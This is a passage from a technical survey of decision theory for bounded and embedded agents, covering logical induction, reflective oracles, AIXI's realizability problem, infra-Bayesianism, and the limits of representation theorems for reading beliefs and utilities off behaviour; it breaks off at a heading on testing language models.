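None of these results applies to any particular day. A trader can win only a limited amount in a finite number of days, so an agent can set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the prices may take extremely long to become accurate, and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, so it leaves Savage's question about the effort of thinking unanswered.

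Even in the limit, the agent can't have every desirable property. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can have coherent credences in the limit and also become certain of every general claim that is true of all numbers as it checks more and more cases.

Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent how to act. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximizing expected utility with the agent's current prices as credences fails, because the agent needs to know what would happen if it took acts that it doesn't take. Suppose it always takes the $5 note because it believes that taking the $10 note would get it nothing. Traders can't profit from correcting this belief, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 note never pays out. Making the agent choose at random now and then would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think that rationality should require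 randomness.

### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore start with choices instead of credences. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't use the rewards of options the agent didn't pick, and it leaves out any effect a choice might have on later problems.

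The agent learns from a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it. Write $e_t$ for the agent's estimate in round $t$, $r_t$ for its reward, and $h_t$ for the reward that a hypothesis promises. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of $e_t - r_t$ must end up at or below zero.
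- It has good reason to reject a hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. As the agent keeps rejecting it, the hypothesis's record, $\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$, must fall without limit.

We can apply this to an agent that repeatedly chooses between $0.60 and a bet on a new, unpredictable digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the $0.60 and promises a reward of $0.60. That promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and its estimate must eventually stay at $0.60 or above. Because the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must receive at least $0.60 on average. The bets pay only $0.50 on average, so the agent must take the $0.60 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

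If the sure payment is only $0.40, a hypothesis can recommend the bet and predict a reward of 0.49. The average reward is 0.50 when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record improves, and the agent can't keep rejecting it and learns to bet. The agent also learns to take the safe option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for the risky option gets nothing whenever the agent tests it. The agent never has to work out what it would have received by choosing differently.

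Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so it will eventually get another chance. The allowances shrink quickly enough that the average overestimate goes to zero.

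The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would have no grounds for rejecting it.

If some option always guarantees a minimum reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average. So an opponent can't keep taking money from the agent if the agent can always refuse to trade. This protection is weaker than de Finetti's, because the agent may lose a great deal before it learns to refuse.

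In many other theories of learning, the agent aims to minimize regret, which is how much more reward it could have received by choosing differently. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lower the agent's reward when rewards depend on predictions of the agent's choice. In one of their examples, an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, but the second would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second option gets only 0.25, but has no regret because the first would have given it the same. Minimizing regret therefore leaves the agent with a third of the reward it would get by always taking the first option.

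### Two learners in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result that allows a wide range of outcomes in a game. It concerns two boundedly rational inductive agents that play the same game in every round. Each agent must eventually average at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both agents more than this, some pair of these agents will settle into a pattern as close to it as we like.

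In Broome's game between twins, each can guarantee a payoff of 1 by being nasty, and each gets 5 if both are nice. To make them cooperate, we can have both be nice in 90% of rounds and estimate a payoff of 4. (We would divide all payoffs by 7 to keep them between 0 and 1.) One hypothesis recommends being nasty and predicts a payoff of 7. Each twin tests it only in rounds when the other is nasty, so the test yields 1 and the hypothesis's record falls. The twins must choose test rounds that the hypotheses can't predict.

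So agents that care only about the current round can learn to cooperate, which some familiar learning rules exclude. But the theorem doesn't show that they will, since other pairs of agents that meet the same conditions end up being nasty in almost every round. The cooperative pair also depends on carefully coordinated tests, which two separately designed agents would have no obvious reason to run.

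### Describing people who get the logic wrong

*A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) drops the requirement that credences be coherent. "The $N$th binary digit of π is 1" is equivalent to "$2^N \times \pi$, rounded down, is odd". Someone who doesn't notice this could have a credence of 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Unlike standard theorems, Elliott's can describe this person.

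The theorem uses preferences among outcomes and simple gambles. A gamble yields outcome $o_1$ if a proposition $P$ is true and $o_2$ if it is false. Elliott allows only gambles where the person believes that $o_1$ implies $P$ and that $o_2$ implies not-$P$. For the bet on π, the first outcome might be "the digit is 1 and I win a bicycle". This ensures that adding the condition to the outcome doesn't change its value. The value of the gamble is then

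$$U(\text{gamble}) = Cr(P)\,U(o_1) + Cr(\text{not-}P)\,U(o_2),$$

where $Cr$ is the person's credence. If $o_1$ has utility 1 and $o_2$ has utility 0, someone who finds the gamble exactly as good as an outcome with utility 0.3 has a credence of 0.3 that the digit is 1. We can measure their credence in the other description of the digit separately, and nothing requires the two to match. The person also doesn't have to maximize expected utility in other choices.

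Elliott still assumes some consistency. People must give equal credences to propositions they believe are equivalent, and if they believe that $A$ is equivalent to $B$ and that $B$ is equivalent to $C$, they must treat $A$ as equivalent to $C$. This is demanding, because a long calculation may consist entirely of obvious steps, and a person can accept each one without putting them together. Elliott expects exceptions and suggests that a weaker assumption might do. The theorem also needs a gamble on every proposition in which the person has a credence, and someone has to supply the list of those propositions from outside.

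Elliott's theorem is meant to infer what ordinary people believe and want from their preferences, so it gives no reason to have one credence rather than another. If someone prices the bet on the $10^{100}$th digit at $0.30, the theorem may help show that this is their real credence, but not that the credence is too low. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality can rule out an agent that keeps making this mistake with new digits forever, but not one that makes it once. Bounded inductive rationality also takes the rewards as given and doesn't imply that the agent's estimates satisfy the laws of probability. To conclude that you should take the $0.60 today, we have to assume that you should already choose as you would eventually learn to. That assumption is plausible for someone who has seen many digits of π, but it doesn't follow from either theory.

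## Worlds larger than the agent's model

An agent can satisfy every axiom in the representation theorems and still never learn what its world is like. These theorems concern how beliefs and preferences fit together at one time, and none of them requires realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The theorems showing that coherent agents eventually do well usually require it.

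Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and finds these equally likely. In fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent is 99.9% confident in the first hypothesis once it has seen ten more heads than tails. Because the coin is fair, the lead switches between heads and tails forever, and the agent keeps going from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other. Most of the time it prices a $1 bet on heads at about $0.67 or $0.33, and someone who knows the coin is fair can make about $0.17 a bet on average. This is not a Dutch book, because no set of these bets guarantees a profit.

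If the agent had given the fair coin any positive probability, it would have learned to predict the coin correctly. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when the true hypothesis has positive probability, a Bayesian's predictions about the whole future converge to the correct ones with probability 1. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues stress that this holds even if the world keeps changing and its future doesn't resemble its past.

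Without realizability, a weaker guarantee survives. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $h(e)$ be the probability that $h$ gives to the evidence $e$. The agent's own probability for $e$ is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. If we penalize a forecaster by $\log_2(1/p)$ for giving probability $p$ to what happens, then

$$\text{agent's total penalty} \le \text{penalty of } h + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

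So the agent with the coin never falls more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. But both hypotheses are wrong, and with each toss the agent falls about 0.085 bits further behind someone who knows the coin is fair. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, an agent may also be badly calibrated, estimate averages badly, or misidentify what causes what.

### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

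One could try to avoid the problem by including every hypothesis that might be true. AIXI comes close by considering every program that could be producing its observations. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, discards programs that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. For any program that tries, we could write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the bit to which the first assigns the lower probability. The second program's output is computable, but the first never learns to predict it. A learner that can predict every computable sequence therefore can't be computable itself. AIXI's hypotheses are all roughly at the level of ordinary programs, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

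Having the true world outside AIXI's hypothesis class matters less for its predictions than for its choices. Even in an uncomputable world, AIXI's total prediction loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true world.

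The difficulty also arises for much simpler agents when they have to predict each other. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' priors can have a grain of truth. Now add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. The best response to this larger set is no longer in the set, and adding it changes the best response again.

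### An oracle that answers questions about itself

To stop this regress, we need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to build one. Their programs can toss coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The questions have the form "does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", and $M$ may consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the oracle $O$ is reflective if

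$$P(M \text{ outputs } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1, \qquad P(M \text{ outputs } 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

That exception prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 more than half the time, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. Answering 0 more than half the time fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the exception allows a random answer.

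To show that one oracle can handle every question, we start with any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers. These probabilities determine how likely each program is to output 1, and therefore which answers are permissible. For each question, the permissible probability of answering 1 is either only 0, only 1, or anything from 0 to 1. These sets of probabilities have no gaps, and they don't change abruptly in a way that would rule out a solution, so a version of Kakutani's theorem implies that some assignment is among those it makes permissible. The same theorem established that an agent can know its own credences to within any margin.

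An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{act } 1) - u(\text{act } 0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u$ is the utility the act would lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average this probability is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is and does what the oracle answers. The world that determines these utilities can contain other agents doing the same thing.

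In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The first player shows heads with probability $a$, and the second with probability $b$. The formula gives $b$ for the first player and $1 - a$ for the second. If $b$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, and $b$ would be 0. Any other departure from 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so $a = b = 1/2$. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by switching alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle.

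Game theorists usually list the players and assume they can randomize. Here the players are ordinary parts of the world, and their randomness comes from the oracle. However, a game can have many equilibria, and these agents coordinate on one because they all consult the same oracle. Two robots from different factories would not have a shared oracle to help them coordinate.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable priors over the set. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but they proved that a program can produce guesses that converge to one. Nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) filled a gap in this work by proving that Bayesian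 players who know the rules of a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough for good play. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing expected utility may avoid an act that it thinks could do permanent damage, and so never discover that the act is safe. The agents they prove successful use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. The positive result is therefore for agents that don't maximize expected utility. It also covers only how an agent acts from the situation it has reached, and a Thompson sampler may have reached that situation by doing the permanent damage that an expected utility maximizer would have tried to avoid.

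### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. The worry is that its hypotheses now gain weight by predicting its actions, even if they predict the rest of the world badly. Its actions also don't come from any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

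Joint AIXI can provably fail in a very simple environment, one that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequence of actions, the agent never settles on the prediction that this will continue, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps that probability above some fixed positive number. The failure is partly due to the fact that some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

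The negative result is weaker than it first seems, because it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because its own behaviour falls within its set of hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues keep the idea of predicting one's own actions and construct a set of hypotheses for which it works. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. They use a Reflective Universal Inductor instead of a reflective oracle. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. They prove that such a predictor exists and that agents using it have a grain of truth.

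These agents behave differently from the ones that consult an oracle. In Broome's game between twins, an oracle agent holds its twin's choice fixed when comparing its own acts, so both twins are nasty and get 1. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can treat its choice as evidence about its twin's, so both twins can be nice and get 5. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring simple universes builds in some of this correlation between agents, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. So giving agents accurate hypotheses about each other doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, since each side can have its own solution to the grain of truth problem.

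The agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. Like the program that takes the $5 note, an agent can still be wrong about an act it never performs.

All these constructions make the agent as powerful as its world. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that this would be true however much memory it had. They model an agent as a pattern running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours' colours. Any agent in the grid occupies finitely many cells, while the world it interacts with has infinitely many possible states.

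### States the agent hadn't thought of

One can change the theorems instead of enlarging the agent. Dietrich imagines a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant, who hasn't thought of tsunamis. Savage's theorem assumes a fixed set of states, so it doesn't cover the change when the planner later thinks of them. In Dietrich's version, the agent has a separate set of states, outcomes and preferences for each level of awareness, and some axioms connect them.

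Suppose the planner gave a quiet future a probability of 0.8 and an earthquake 0.2, then thinks of a tsunami and gives it 0.1. Dietrich's theorem requires him to shrink the old probabilities in proportion, to 0.72 and 0.18, so that a quiet future is still four times as likely as an earthquake. The reason is an extended version of Savage's P2. A bet on an earthquake and a bet on a quiet future both lose in all other states, so the planner's preference between them shouldn't change when he thinks of more such states. His old events therefore keep their order of likelihood, and with enough coin tosses to compare them with, they also keep their ratios. The utilities of old outcomes also stay the same, except that their zero and unit may change.

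Dietrich relaxes Savage's axiom P6, which forced the agent to distinguish infinitely many states. The planner may now have only three states, provided that he could add coin tosses or something similar whenever he needed finer events, without disturbing his other preferences. This suits a small agent much better because it never has to represent every refinement at once. The underlying world must still allow endless refinement, and the agent must respond to every refinement in an orderly way.

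The agent no longer has a stable set of beliefs. The theorem does not determine how likely the tsunami should be, and it lets the agent's probability for an event depend on how the agent describes the event. In one of Dietrich's examples, someone who thinks only of "war" finds it likely, but finds it unlikely after realizing that one of two countries would have to attack first and that neither seems inclined to. Suppose his credence in war is 0.6 at first, and he pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if there is a war. The seller, who needs no inside information about the two countries, then mentions the two possible attacks. The bettor gives each a credence of 0.1, so he sells the bet back for $0.20 and has lost $0.40 whether or not there is a war.

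### Judging acts by the worst case

An agent might also respond to its ignorance by not settling on a single probability. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences violate P2, because the second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair. No probability fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires it to be less likely.

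A set of probabilities does fit them if the agent considers every possible proportion of black to yellow and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning.

| Bet | Lowest probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a representation theorem for such agents. They kept Completeness, Transitivity and a form of Continuity, and assumed that the agent isn't indifferent between everything and that an act is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state. Their acts yield lotteries with known chances, which let them replace Independence with two weaker axioms about mixtures. Under the first, mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. Under the second, if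 the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while either bet alone might have no chance of winning.

Preferences meet these axioms if and only if there are a utility $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probabilities such that the agent ranks acts by

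$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The set is unique, so the theorem still derives something like beliefs from preferences.

Giving up P2 can make this agent miss sure gains unless it foresees the offers. It will pay nothing for a $1 bet on black and at most about $0.33 for a $1 bet on "not black". If someone offers it the first for $0.30 and later, unexpectedly, the second for $0.40, it refuses both, although together they would have cost $0.70 and paid $1 for certain. It misses this gain because it often refuses to take either side of a bet, which is also how it avoids sure losses.

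### Partial descriptions of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor applied this idea to learning. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that their theory, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for worlds more complex than any of the agent's hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent that can't learn everything about its world may still learn some of the world's properties. For example, it may notice that every other bit it receives is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are 0. The agent relies on the zeros and prepares for the worst case on the other bits.

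*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how the agent can combine such hypotheses. The agent averages over the hypotheses it has reason to weight and takes the worst case over the rest. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution and has a weight, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

Learning from observations is the hard part. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, you see the result of a fair coin toss and then say "heads" or "tails". You are in one of two environments, Copy or Reverse, and have no idea how likely each is. In Copy, your reward is 1 if you name the side you saw and 0 otherwise. In Reverse, your reward after tails is 0.5 whatever you say, but after heads it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best choice after tails is to say "tails". The table compares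 two plans for what to say after heads.

| After heads, say | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

So before the toss you plan to say "tails" (leaving aside plans that randomize). If the coin then lands heads, saying "heads" gives 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse, and saying "tails" gives the opposite. The worst case is 0 either way, so you no longer have a reason to keep to your plan.

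Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by having the agent remember what each environment would have given it if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. The agent adds these amounts to what it can still get, which recovers the table, and so it says "tails". Formally, each member of the agent's set becomes a pair $(m, b)$, where $m$ assigns weights to the possible histories and $b$ is a number. Under this pair, a reward function $f$ has value $m(f) + b$. When the agent observes something, it removes the excluded histories from $m$, adds to $b$ the reward they would have brought, and then rescales the whole set.

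Infra-Bayesianism keeps dynamic consistency by letting ruled-out possibilities affect the agent's choices. The agent must therefore track how well it would have done in situations that never arose, which is a considerable burden for an agent with little memory.

The worst-case rule can also handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one environment for each possible prediction and pretends that it would get an infinite reward for proving the prediction wrong. The worst environment is then always one where the prediction is right. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the Nirvana trick. It works as stated only for agents that don't randomize. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems with finitely many outcomes, and it also chose the better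 option in Newcomb's problem. Its worst-case losses were lower than those of standard learners in an environment with unknown probabilities.

This theory still requires realizability, but in a form that is much easier to satisfy. At least one of the agent's partial descriptions must be true, and a partial description can be short even if the world is enormous. It can also be too vague to help. If an agent rules nothing out, then for every policy it considers some environment possible in which that policy gets the lowest possible reward. All policies then have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

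## Reading beliefs and utilities off behaviour

People often use representation theorems to infer what an agent believes and wants from what it chooses. This is useful for agents whose inner workings are hard to inspect, such as people and large neural networks. But an agent's choices can fit a probability function and a utility function perfectly even if it believes and wants something else.

### Beliefs that aren't probabilities

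The football fan and Ana both had preferences that fit more than one probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that such preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. If Savage's theorem gives an agent a probability $P$ and a utility $u$, Zynda defines a rival belief function

$$b(E) = 9P(E) + 1,$$

which runs from 1 to 10. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, but "heads or tails" gets only 10. Suppose the agent has these beliefs and values an act $f$ by the rule

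$$V(f) = \sum_o \big(b(f \text{ yields } o) - 1\big)\,u(o).$$

$V$ is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks acts in the same order as expected utility does. The agent's preferences therefore show that it has probabilities only if we already assume it maximizes expected utility.

Zynda's formula changes only the zero and the unit, so one can reasonably reply that $b$ and $P$ describe the same state of mind on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. This reply doesn't work for Meacham and Weisberg's function, $f(p) = 1/(1-p) - 2$, which is infinite when $p$ is 1.

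| Probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9p + 1$ | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.91 |
| $1/(1-p) - 2$ | −1 | 0 | 8 | 98 |

In the first two rows, the step from the second column of numbers to the third is bigger than the step from the third to the fourth. In the last row it is much smaller. If all three rows represent the same beliefs, then only the order of the numbers is real, and nobody is ever *much* more confident of one thing than of another. Zynda is willing to accept this. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of a difference in confidence helps to explain what people do. You would hardly hesitate to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien.

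### Why the theorems make poor foundations

Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that a description can fit an agent without being true of it. We can describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows which plan would endanger her, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires, because his preferences haven't changed.

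Calling this case impossible would be a further claim about how minds work. If the claim is about actual people, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, and psychologists have theories that predict such choices better than expected utility does. We could limit the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms, but we have no evidence about what such people would be like. Or we could define "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Most people would then have no credences, and anyone who did would maximize expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

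The same gap weakens the argument that we *ought* to maximize expected utility. Even if our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows only that they ought to fit some probability and utility. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones would maximize his expected utility by drinking a fine whisky, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He breaks no axiom as long as a puritan who maximizes expected utility could have the same preferences. The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding a rule that you should prefer to stake a prize on whichever of two propositions you are more confident of. But the beliefs in the last row of the table satisfy this rule too, because they come in the same order as the probabilities.

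Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works in the opposite direction, from probabilities and utilities to preferences. He starts with a few preferences that follow from dominance and adds cases in which an agent should be indifferent. If you should prefer $A$ to $B$ and be indifferent between $B$ and $C$, you should prefer $A$ to $C$. For example, suppose the options have these utilities, depending on a fair coin:

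| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | 1 |
| $B$ | 2 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0 | 2 |

$A$ dominates $B$ but not $C$. If swapping the results of equally likely events makes no difference, $B$ is as good as $C$, so you should prefer $A$ to $C$. With enough principles about indifference, Easwaran recovers all the preferences of standard expected utility theory. Someone who finds Allais's example convincing can change one of the principles and keep the rest.

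This seems a better way to justify expected utility, because each step gives a reason for a preference. But the probabilities now need a separate justification. Easwaran would like to get them from Joyce's accuracy argument, but if Pruss is right, that argument mainly persuades people who already think rational credences are probabilities. An observer also can't use this approach to find out what an agent believes, since it starts from the agent's beliefs.

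### Choosing the states to fit the agent

An observer also has to choose which states and outcomes to use in describing an agent's options, and this choice can determine whether the agent's preferences fit expected utility. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) describes a 2016 result by the economist Konrad Grabiszewski about finite problems in which the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and monotone. (Monotone means roughly that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state.) Even if such preferences don't fit expected utility in the original description, they always fit it with some other set of states.

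No assignment of probabilities to the three colours in Ellsberg's urn, for example, fits the usual preferences. But suppose the person suspects that the organizer will rig the urn, putting in 60 yellow balls if they bet on black and 60 black balls if they bet on "red or yellow". We can then define states by what the urn would contain after each bet. Each bet has the lowest chance of winning that the urn allows, as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Ordinary expected utility therefore fits both preferences, whether or not the person actually suspects this.

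Blume and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory gets its empirical content from what the states and outcomes mean. An apparent violation may therefore show only that the agent and the experimenter understand the problem differently. Their own theory derives the states and outcomes, along with the probability and utility, from the agent's preferences among simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else do nothing". Two descriptions of one event can count as different events for the agent, so the theory can represent someone who doesn't notice that the descriptions are equivalent. But we learn less from finding a representation when we have more freedom in choosing it.

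### Goals and beliefs for any machine

Often an observer has no information about a system's preferences beyond its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suppose that we know how a robot would respond to every possible series of inputs. We then look for an imaginary environment, with some event that counts as success, in which the robot's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. If we find one, we can consistently say that the robot believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed.

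But we can always find an environment in which the robot's behaviour is optimal, because all behaviour is equally good when success is impossible. We could require the robot's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one, but McGregor and colleagues prove that some environment meets this requirement exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which doing anything else makes success impossible. A clock that ticks every second then counts as believing that success will become impossible if it misses a tick. Randomized behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because the deterministic behaviours it mixes would do just as well.

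Even a sensible interpretation of the robot's behaviour may assign it beliefs that its evidence doesn't support. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X. Otherwise, it enters room Y and hasn't yet succeeded. It can't tell the rooms apart, and in each it can press a red button, which brings success only in X, or a blue one, which brings success only in Y. It should press blue, because it has already succeeded if it is in X, so the button matters only in Y. Someone who saw only this choice might think the robot was confident it was in Y, though the probability of Y is only 10%.

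Limited memory also makes it harder to read beliefs off behaviour. In one example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He never gets home if he always turns off or never does, but if he tosses a coin at each exit he has a 1/4 chance. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, the best behaviour has no interpretation in which the driver's beliefs update in the way their theory requires. So an embedded agent can do as well as its memory allows and still not fit the theory. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't identify which of many consistent interpretations is best.

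### What competence reveals

We can learn more if we know an agent's goals and know it is good at achieving them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can then extract a model of the agent's environment from its behaviour. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the chances of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state completely and acts deterministically. We give it goals that require up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

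Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another. For $n > 1$, the agent's behaviour gives us an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent can try to show that the action leads to the second state at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, or that it does so more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so we can estimate the transition's probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches.

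If $P$ is 1/2, a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps lets us find it to within 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives us the same accuracy with goals of 501 steps. For rare transitions, the error can be large relative to $P$. If $P$ is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent is about 0.006, so the agent may know very little about unlikely events. If an agent pursues only goals for the next step, we may learn nothing about these probabilities, even when it performs perfectly.

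Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the length of the longest goals at which the agent did well on average.

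According to their comparison, Savage's theorem can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing, whereas their method recovers the true probabilities. Their method also requires only the action the agent takes, not its ranking of all the others. If we assume instead that the agent does well *according to its own model*, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong, but this presupposes that the agent has a model.

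Richens and colleagues' theorem is compatible with McGregor and colleagues' result, because it fixes the goals and requires the agent to actually achieve them, while McGregor and colleagues let the observer invent both the goal and the environment. The theorem's conditions are hard for an embedded agent to meet, since it never sees the complete state of its world. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

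### Testing language models

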